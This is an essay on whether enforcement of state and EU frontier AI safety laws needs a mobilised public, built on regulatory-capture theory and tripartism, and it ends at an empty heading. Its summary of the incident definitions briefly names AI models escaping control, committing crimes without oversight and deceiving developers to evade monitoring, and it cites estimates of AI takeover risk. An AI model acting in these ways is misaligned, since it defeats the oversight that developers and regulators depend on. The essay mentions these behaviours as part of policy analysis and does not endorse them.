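# Does enforcing AI safety rules require a mobilised public? Regulators, journalists, investors and constituents

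## Enforcement, public attention and the AI safety rules now in force

AI safety rules are laws that require the companies building the most capable general AI models to assess, disclose and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such rules since 2024. A rule changes what a company does only if somebody enforces it, through inspections, demands for information, orders, lawsuits or penalties. Enforcement takes officials' time and money, and the companies can afford to resist it.

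In one account of enforcement, the public plays the central part. Citizens who know about a danger and act on it keep regulators funded and willing, lead officials to act on a newspaper's findings, strengthen the position of shareholders who ask for audits, and make lawmakers attentive. In the strongest version, enforcement does not happen without an active public. Rival accounts attribute enforcement to expert agencies that have secure budgets and legal powers, or to accidents that leave officials little choice. Which account is right affects whether people who want the rules to work should spend their money on campaigns or on inspectors.

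### From a broken rule to a penalty

Suppose a developer publishes a promise to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and then releases one untested. Under California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan is liable to a penalty. Before that liability changes the company's conduct, someone has to detect the breach, investigate it, decide to act, impose a remedy and follow up. Somebody can stall the process at any step.

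Detection depends mostly on the developer, because the test records sit on its servers and the people who know about the omission work for it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model and had reason to dwell on its gaps, but the text of the law supports this criticism. SB 53 creates no inspectorate and gives no agency the power to enter premises, test models or commission audits.

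State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, conduct the investigations. According to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*, they can issue civil investigative demands, subpoena documents and compel testimony. A company can slow an investigation by disputing the scope of a demand, claiming trade secrecy, or handing over more material than a small office can read. A lack of technical staff may also stall an investigation. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, apparently the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI. According to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related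 Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), the unit was still recruiting its lawyers in late November, about five weeks before the state's frontier AI law takes effect.

In California and New York, only the Attorney General can enforce the safety duties; citizens and rival companies cannot sue over a breach. An attorney general who is busy with other cases, or who doubts this one, can decline to act without giving a reason. Public attention can influence enforcement most directly at this step, because many attorneys general are elected and, as Mondaq argues, therefore feel pressure to act early on AI harms that voters care about. Elections can also interrupt a case. Thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January 2027, and while The Legal 500 notes that some of them campaigned on issues such as AI safety, any of them may drop a case that a predecessor began.

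At the remedy stage, the company can contest the facts, appeal, or settle for less than the law allows. Follow-up then depends on officials who may have moved on to other work and a company that may have changed its promise. SB 53 lets a developer revise its safety plan at any time without official approval, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example could pay its penalty and lawfully replace the promise it broke with a weaker one.

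Officials also influence companies without taking enforcement action. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* notes that businesses study agency guidance, strategic plans, speeches and even private correspondence for signs of what officials want. A speech may well change a company's behaviour, but it counts as enforcement only when a demand, an order or a lawsuit follows.

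### Opinion, salience and mobilisation

"Public pressure" covers several different things. One person tells a pollster that she favours safety rules for AI. Another, asked which issues matter most to him, puts AI near the top, above taxes and crime. A third phones her state representative to ask why nobody is investigating a company that skipped its safety tests.

The nurse has contributed to public opinion, which is what people say they want when surveyed. Answering took her little effort, and she may never think about the subject again. Her son's ranking shows salience, the weight people give an issue compared with others. AI would be just as salient to him if he thought the rules were a disaster. Only the daughter has mobilised. Public mobilisation is action that puts pressure on officials or companies, and it includes voting on an issue, contacting representatives, complaining, protesting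 and boycotting.

A survey in which most people support AI rules does not measure how many would call anyone about them. Salience falls between support and mobilisation. It makes mobilisation more likely, and it may influence an elected official who expects calls, even before any come.

The claim about enforcement likewise comes in three strengths, and different evidence would refute each. If mobilisation is necessary, officials do not enforce a rule against a resisting company without it. One well-documented case of an agency forcing a company to comply, despite the company's real opposition and while the public took no interest, would refute this. A defender of the claim can reply that the officials feared a future public outcry. That reply deserves consideration if memos or testimony show the fear. Without such evidence, the same reply could be made to any counterexample, and the claim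 would be untestable.

If mobilisation helps, it makes enforcement more likely, faster or tougher. A single case proves little for or against this claim. A comparison of similar violations under similar agencies would refute it if enforcement came at the same rate with and without public pressure. Such comparisons are hard to do well because a fatal accident can prompt the public and the regulator to act at the same time, even if neither influenced the other.

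If public mobilisation is sufficient for enforcement, then enough pressure will bring enforcement even where the agency lacks money, powers or proof. A loud and lasting campaign about a plain breach that ended with no inspection, suit or penalty would refute that claim. Mobilisation could easily help without being necessary or sufficient, so a protest that comes before a fine is at most evidence that mobilisation helps.

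### The rules and who enforces them

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share the same core regulatory template. They apply to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer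 or user.

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the safety plan in the example above. In it, the developer must explain how it sets danger thresholds, tests against them, secures its models from theft and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

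Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, and this can be property damage of more than $1 billion with nobody hurt. The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside tests designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that looks less hard for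 incidents has fewer to report.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and far less for the leading developers, although several violations could add up. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. SB 53 also does not provide for an order to halt or withdraw a model. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

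New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The remaining differences affect enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, which makes it less dependent on the state's general revenue. Wiley Rein adds that the office can write regulations, possibly including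 further reporting duties after an incident, and can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that it is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Their terms are taken here from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier version than the one the governor signed. Under that version, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and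 payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

The Illinois auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, not whether the model is safe. A company that faithfully carried out a modest safety plan could receive a clean report. But the audit is the only routine outside check in any of the three laws, and it would probably catch the skipped test in the example above, which the other two states might never learn about.

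| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
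| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

*The Illinois deadlines and recipients are those of the engrossed bill.*

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and only the European Commission can enforce those duties. Since August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than any of the state laws allow.

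The Commission also reads the duty to report incidents more widely. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure as "serious incidents". This would probably include a theft of weights that hurts nobody, which falls outside California's definition. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding. The accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, is voluntary.

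Even among supporters of the approach, it is an open question whether American states have the capacity to use their laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also counts the sorting of incident reports among the choices that will shape the law for years. This comes close to the complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, though in friendlier terms, that the government still has to build most of its capacity to verify companies' claims. One of the report's writers has since moved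 to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, so in this case at least, the regulator and a regulated company were recruiting from the same small group of experts.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Transparency rules are also easier to enforce, because a state needs far fewer engineers to check that a company has published a document than to police technical standards. It loses that advantage if it also wants to check whether the document is true.

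### What outsiders can see

People outside government can react only to what they know. Under the state laws, companies publish their promises, but reports of what went wrong go to officials in confidence.

Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but companies may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A company that does so must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. Illinois also requires developers to post a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. California and Illinois also exempt the reports that employees file under the whistleblower provisions. California's stated reason is that releasing such documents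 could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a serious reason to withhold a report that describes, say, a working method of attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the bare fact that an incident occurred.

Lawmakers receive an annual digest of anonymised and aggregated information. A reader of California's digest might learn that developers reported four incidents in a year, but not which companies were involved or whether all four reports came from one company. The public therefore can't use the digest to identify a company to picket or boycott.

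Confidentiality also leaves gaps in what government officials know. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General has the power to sue. The office may pass reports to the Attorney General but is not required to. New York's office must "consider" doing so. Illinois's engrossed text avoids the problem by sending incident reports to both the responsible office and the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would inform more officials about incidents, but not the public.

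Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Under the law, the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review reports from the public. SB 53 gives stronger standing to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them if they have reasonable cause to disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and they can go to court themselves. The protection covers disclosure to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it does not mention journalists.

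### Where resistance comes from

Companies and their allies can oppose a law before it passes, resist it while officials apply it, or try to have it removed altogether. Lobbying has most of its effect early. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry pressure weakened it. Both companies and the federal government can challenge laws in court. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The same order directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Brennen counted 29 states that had enacted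 AI laws by 1 July 2026, against 39 at the same point in 2025, but found no simple link between the broadband money at stake and which states held back. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would go furthest. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, but the idea has kept returning. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that overregulation will discourage development. SB 53 itself does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

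## The case that enforcement needs a mobilised public

Companies can resist a rule for years because they employ lawyers and lobbyists. The people the rule protects have other things to do, and most have never heard of it. The case for a mobilised public draws on the work of economists and political scientists, who have studied this imbalance since the 1960s. Most of them were trying to explain how laws pass, so applying their ideas to enforcement requires extra steps in the argument.

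### Why companies out-organise the public

The case starts from an argument the economist Mancur Olson made in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People benefit from clean air whether or not they help bring it about. If one person's effort makes little difference, she does best to leave the work to others, and when everyone reasons this way, the work doesn't get done. Small groups avoid this problem more easily because each member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify the effort.

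Suppose a safety rule costs five companies $100 million a year each and saves 100 million people an average of $10 a year. The rule is worth having, since it saves people $1 billion a year and costs companies $500 million. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while for a citizen, the evening it takes to write to her representative is probably worth more than the $10 she stands to gain.

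The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, he took from Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers would organise better than scattered consumers. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. The paper became the classic statement of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. Stigler never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

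Stigler's rule is too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article and gives that famous sentence as the main example. Industries sometimes lose, as the passage of SB 53 showed. A theory in which industry always gets the regulation it wants can't explain why companies bother to fight.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained the exceptions better in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), where he sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits.

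| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few bear the costs** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Many bear the costs** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Stigler's account best fits client politics, where an industry wins a favour at the expense of a public that barely notices. AI safety rules fall under entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers bear the burden while everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. Wilson thought such laws could pass if a "policy entrepreneur" stirred up public feeling, often with the help of a scandal or crisis, and put the industry on the defensive. His model was Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who campaigned for car safety in the 1960s.

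Wilson extended the argument in *Bureaucracy* (1989) in a way that bears on enforcement. An agency created by such a campaign faces a hostile industry from the start. Its allies may tire or move on to another cause, but the industry stays. On this view, the public has to remain interested after the law is signed, or the agency will face the companies alone. Whether public support usually fades, and whether enforcement weakens with it, are empirical questions that the typology can't settle.

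The AI industry is also less united than Wilson's category implies. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If developers disagree about regulation, a regulator may find an ally inside the industry and so need the public's support less. But the companies may still unite against an agency once it starts demanding their documents.

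### What changes when voters pay attention

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, explains why public attention might matter so much. Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers. Managers tended to get the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject. Politicians expected no votes for mastering such a technical matter, so they deferred to the managers' expertise and often left the drafting to committees where business had strong influence. Executive pay, by contrast, made people angry, which gave politicians a reason to learn about the subject and act against managers' wishes.

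Culpepper's main variable is salience. He argues that politicians respond to voters who care about an issue, whether or not anybody protests, so his argument supports a weaker claim than that enforcement needs mobilisation.

His cases also concern the making of rules, but enforcement usually gets even less public attention. A legislature votes in public, whereas an attorney general who decides against opening an investigation may leave no public trace. It therefore seems reasonable to expect business to do even better in enforcement. This extrapolates from corporate governance, and AI enforcement could turn out differently, not least because public attention may also bring in politicians who side with the companies.

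Public attention could change an official's decision, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose an attorney general expects a case against a large developer to do her 10 units of harm, through a long lawsuit, hostile advertising at the next election and pressure on her budget. If she ignores a clear breach and the public finds out, the damage to her reputation is 40 units. While hardly anyone follows the subject, she puts the chance of being found out at 5 per cent. The expected harm from inaction is then 2 units, so she leaves the case alone. Once newspapers and voters take an interest, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the expected harm to 20 units, so she sues. The threshold is 25 per cent, where the expected harm from inaction equals the harm from suing.

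By the same sum, enforcement can happen without the public. If the attorney general puts a value of 12 units on upholding the law for its own sake, she sues even when nobody is watching. A secure budget would also help, by reducing the 10 units of trouble. But if the company can raise the trouble to 30 units, a 50 per cent chance of exposure is no longer enough to make her sue. So public attention is necessary only in offices where the officials' own commitment is weak relative to the retaliation they fear. How common such offices are is an empirical question.

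### Legislators and fire alarms

Legislators can put pressure on an agency too, since they control its budget and powers. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

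McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer "fire alarms", where they respond to complaints from outside, to "police patrols", where they inspect agencies themselves. A legislator on patrol spends hours on decisions nobody objects to and may still miss the one that angers her voters. With an alarm, other people look for problems and she gets the credit for responding. Congress may therefore control its agencies even when it appears idle. But this arrangement depends on outsiders to raise the alarm, and advocates of a mobilised public find support for their view in that dependence.

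For an alarm to lead to enforcement, an outsider has to notice the failure, a legislator has to take up the complaint, and the agency has to respond. The evidence is strongest on the agency's response. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, and a field experiment in China has tested whether regulators also respond directly to citizens' complaints about polluters. Less is known about the legislators. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars understood the institutions of political control far better than they understood when individual legislators choose to intervene. Each legislator may prefer to leave the work to a colleague.

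Outsiders are probably the weakest link in enforcing AI rules. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind interest groups that could see what an agency was doing. But Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are, on the whole, less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely. Incident reports are also confidential, so a group that wants to complain about New York's handling of an AI incident may not know the incident took place.

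A company that dislikes an investigation can also raise the alarm with legislators. It knows exactly what the agency has asked for, and it can send a lobbyist to a legislator's office the same afternoon. Olson's reasoning suggests that companies will do this more often than citizens. If so, fire-alarm oversight would tend to weaken enforcement unless the public was organised enough to respond. The alarms also have to be informative, but complainants can exaggerate, and public alarm can grow through repetition in what critics call an availability cascade. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, noted that scholars on both sides had often assumed their conclusion, some by supposing that expert officials would mislead legislators and others by supposing that oversight would stop them.

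### How cooperation turns into capture

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite went further than a complaints procedure and proposed "tripartism", in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a full third party. They began with a game that the political scientist John Scholz had devised about sulphur pollution. Each year the firm either complies with the purpose of the rule or evades it, and the regulator either cooperates, overlooking technical breaches, or enforces every requirement strictly.

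| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

The $4 million case arises when a firm develops a cheaper way of removing sulphur and the regulator then insists on the legally required scrubber as well. Evading saves the firm $1 million whether or not the regulator is strict, and being strict removes another 25 tons whether or not the firm evades. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, the firm evades and the regulator is strict, so 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer to see 100 tons removed for $2 million.

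The regulator and the firm can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. Under a strategy called tit for tat, the regulator starts by cooperating, gets strict after the firm evades, and cooperates again when the firm complies. A firm that evades saves $1 million this year but pays $1 million more than it needed to in every later year of conflict. On these figures, compliance pays if the firm values next year's money at least half as much as this year's.

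This kind of cooperation needs familiarity between regulators and companies. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more likely to be cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the same conditions also encourage capture and corruption. AI safety regulation already meets several of these conditions, since it covers a handful of developers, and regulators and companies recruit from the same small pool of experts.

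Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture by a number, α, which is the weight that a regulator gives to the firm's interests:

regulator's payoff = (1 − α) × public payoff + α × firm's payoff

The regulator cares only about the public goal at α = 0 and wants whatever the firm wants at α = 1. Suppose each side values exploiting the other's cooperation at 4, mutual cooperation at 3, mutual conflict at 2 and cooperating with a cheat at 1. If the regulator tolerates an evasive firm, the public side's payoff is 1 and the firm's is 4. Weighted by 1 − α and α, these give the regulator 1 + 3α, while conflict gives it 2. The regulator therefore prefers tolerating evasion to conflict once α exceeds one third. Tit for tat then collapses, because the firm knows it won't be punished for evasion.

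They call this "inefficient capture" when it destroys cooperation that was working. They call it "zero-sum capture" when the regulator and firm were already in conflict and the regulator gives up, since the firm gains at the public's expense. They also describe an "efficient capture" that helps everyone. A regulator that cares somewhat about the firm will resist the temptation to punish it when it complies, so conflict may give way to cooperation. But with the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that benefit also appears only when α passes one third, and at that point the firm gains even more by cheating.

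### What a third player changes

Under tripartism, the public-interest group has access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If the regulator tolerates evasion, the group can see this and take the firm to court itself. It can also punish the regulator for failing to punish the firm.

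Giving groups the power to sue makes capture more expensive. A firm must now win over every such group as well as the regulator, because any one of them can bring the case, while the benefit of evading the rule stays the same. Suppose that evasion saves a firm $1 million and that winning over each watchdog costs $400,000. Capturing the regulator and one group costs $800,000, which is still less than the firm saves. Adding a second group raises the cost to $1.2 million, so the firm is better off complying. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists can't be bought at any price, and suggest that a company would be foolish to offer Ralph Nader a bribe.

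The public-interest group also makes leniency less attractive to the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that much leniency occurs because fights with firms are unpleasant and create extra work, not because of lobbying. If leniency leads to a fight with the group, officials can no longer avoid conflict by going easy on the firm. The regulator can also stay on decent terms with the firm while imposing a penalty, since both know that the group would otherwise step in. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, regulators who want to get tough already leak information to outside groups to bring pressure on themselves.

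Ayres and Braithwaite also give a democratic reason for mobilising the public. Voters have some influence over what a law requires, but companies are much better at taking part in the years of negotiation over how officials apply it, so the law as applied drifts away from the law as written. They borrow from the political scientist Murray Edelman the idea that scattered publics receive symbolic rewards while concentrated interests receive tangible ones. For example, a campaign may celebrate the passage of its law and find out ten years later that nobody has enforced it.

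The state AI laws fall well short of tripartism because they withhold incident reports from outside groups and, in California and New York, leave lawsuits over the safety duties to the Attorney General. A legislature could fill these gaps, and public pressure might help persuade it to, but a larger or angrier public would not fill them by itself.

Tripartism also requires less of ordinary people than "mobilised public" suggests. Ayres and Braithwaite reject mass participation as unrealistic and expect "extended periods of peaceful apathy punctuated by infrequent ringing of alarm bells". A few people have to read the documents and be ready to object publicly. The theory supports relying on well-informed watchdogs with legal powers more than it supports keeping the whole population permanently active.

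### Who watches the watchdogs

Ayres and Braithwaite worried that companies could capture public-interest groups too. Appointing another body to watch the group wouldn't solve this, because somebody would then have to watch that body. They propose making the position of watchdog contestable. The group's members must be able to see the deals it makes and vote out leaders who betray their interests, and rival groups must be able to take its place. A company that bribed every existing group could still face a new one.

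That answer depends on members who pay attention. In AI safety, few people outside the companies could assess a developer's test results, and some of them may hope to work for a developer one day, so it may be hard to find a rival group with the necessary skills. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare.

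Groups may also be too aggressive. An organisation that raises money through conflict can gain more from losing a court case than from a sensible compromise. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that labour involvement, which he measured by complaints per worker, made enforcement less effective. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the causation may run the other way, since workers complain more where enforcement is poor. They also argue that excluding groups makes them more aggressive, because a group that can't tell whether a firm is complying does best to attack regardless, whereas one with full information can attack only the firms that cheat. If they are right, the secrecy of the state AI laws will reduce public pressure and make it more likely to fall on firms that comply.

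Studies of worker safety committees led them to think that weakness and apathy were bigger problems than zeal. They say that tripartism won't work where the weaker party lacks power and information, and that their case for it is "purely theoretical". The argument shows how a third party could prevent capture, but it doesn't estimate how often regulators are captured or how often a group has corrected a captured regulator.

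### Fines and publicity

Advocates of public pressure often expect bad publicity to deter a company more than a fine would, because fines can be small relative to revenue. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year. Suppose this developer could save $1.5 million by skipping a safety test and sees a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. The expected fine is $200,000, and even if the developer were certain to be caught, the fine would be less than the amount it saved.

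Now suppose the public would hear of the breach and the company would lose 2 per cent of its revenue, or $10 million, as customers left. The expected loss rises to $2.2 million, and the test becomes the cheaper choice. A loss of only $6.5 million from publicity, or 1.3 per cent of revenue, would be enough to change the decision.

The $10 million is an assumption, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. Business customers who have built products on a model may stay with it through a scandal, and many users will never hear of the breach. Publicity also depends partly on enforcement, because people outside the company may first learn of the breach from a lawsuit by the Attorney General. A larger fine would be a more direct solution. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that if the maximum penalty is too low, a bold firm will find offences whose gains outweigh any available punishment.

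Braithwaite's own work on shaming suggests that how a breach is publicised matters. He argues that executives are more likely to accept criticism from people with whom they have a continuing relationship of respect, while stigma from a distance tends to provoke anger and resistance. A press campaign could therefore make a breach more damaging to the company but also make the company harder to deal with. Only evidence about developers' behaviour can show whether they respond more to lost business, to embarrassment or to neither.

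### The argument about AI

In 2026 some AI safety advocates argued that political will, rather than research, had become the bottleneck in reducing the risk from AI. They point out that companies have not adopted many of the precautions researchers already recommend. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, gave its highest overall score to Anthropic, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. The advocates think competition stops companies from closing this gap voluntarily, so officials will have to make them.

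They cite estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of how likely AI systems are to take over under different levels of political will. His "Plan D" is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in development. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84 per cent. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent, which lowers the relative reduction to 58 per cent.

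These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the size of the revision gives an idea of how uncertain they are. They also can't isolate the effect of enforcement, because Plan A combines it with an international agreement and a slowdown, either of which might account for most of the difference. Even if the figures are right, they don't provide an estimate of what stricter enforcement of SB 53 would achieve.

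Political will is also distinct from public mobilisation. Some advocates who call political will the bottleneck want to focus on repeated private meetings with the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs shape policy. A mass movement is unnecessary if a few hundred well-briefed officials would enforce the rules.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues for going to the public. She doubts that a shocking incident would change minds by itself. She says a "warning shot" can change someone's mind only if they already regarded such an event as a sign of danger, can quickly recognise it as one, and can see an obvious next step. Campaigners therefore need to explain the danger before the incident happens. Researchers could test this claim by comparing how prepared and unprepared audiences react to the same incident.

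Other advocates argue that enforcement itself needs an attentive public, because regulators, journalists and shareholders all depend on one. Sceptics within the AI safety field reply that polls already show broad support for caution, so campaigners should instead lobby policymakers or reduce the industry's opposition. Campaigners answer that this support is shallow and will fade after a law passes unless someone sustains it, because the industry will keep opposing the law.

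## The case that expert institutions or accidents do the work

Some people who want strict enforcement would rather keep the public out of it. They think a safety agency works best when it has skilled staff, secure money and some distance from the news, and that a campaign is likely to make it focus on the wrong dangers. Others doubt that agencies or campaigns achieve much until a visible disaster prompts officials to act, and think campaigners matter mainly because they have a proposal ready when that happens.

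### Regulators at a distance from the public

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and soon to join the Supreme Court, argued for keeping regulators at a distance from public pressure. One of his examples was a case from his own court. Companies had spent years cleaning up a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, and one of them was contesting the final stage, which would cost $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning it would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

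Breyer called this "tunnel vision". He also thought that agencies chose which dangers to regulate almost at random, and that some rules cost vastly more per life saved than others. He blamed a vicious circle. People misjudge technical risks, so Congress gives agencies strict and detailed instructions. The agencies are unsure of the science, so they make cautious assumptions that lead to decisions that look arbitrary. Trust in the agencies falls, and people press Congress for even stricter instructions.

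To break the circle, Breyer proposed a small group of career officials with experience in the health and environmental agencies, in Congress and in the White House budget office. They would compare risks across government and shift effort to where it would save the most lives. He wanted the group to have enough prestige and political protection to resist a scare, and hoped the public would come to trust it because of its results.

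Breyer worried mostly about agencies that do too much about small risks. A state AI regulator with a few lawyers and no inspectors is more likely to do too little about large ones, and Breyer's group would have little regulatory effort to redirect. His plan also gives outsiders few ways to notice if the officials start to favour industry, the danger that capture theory describes.

### How an alarm feeds itself

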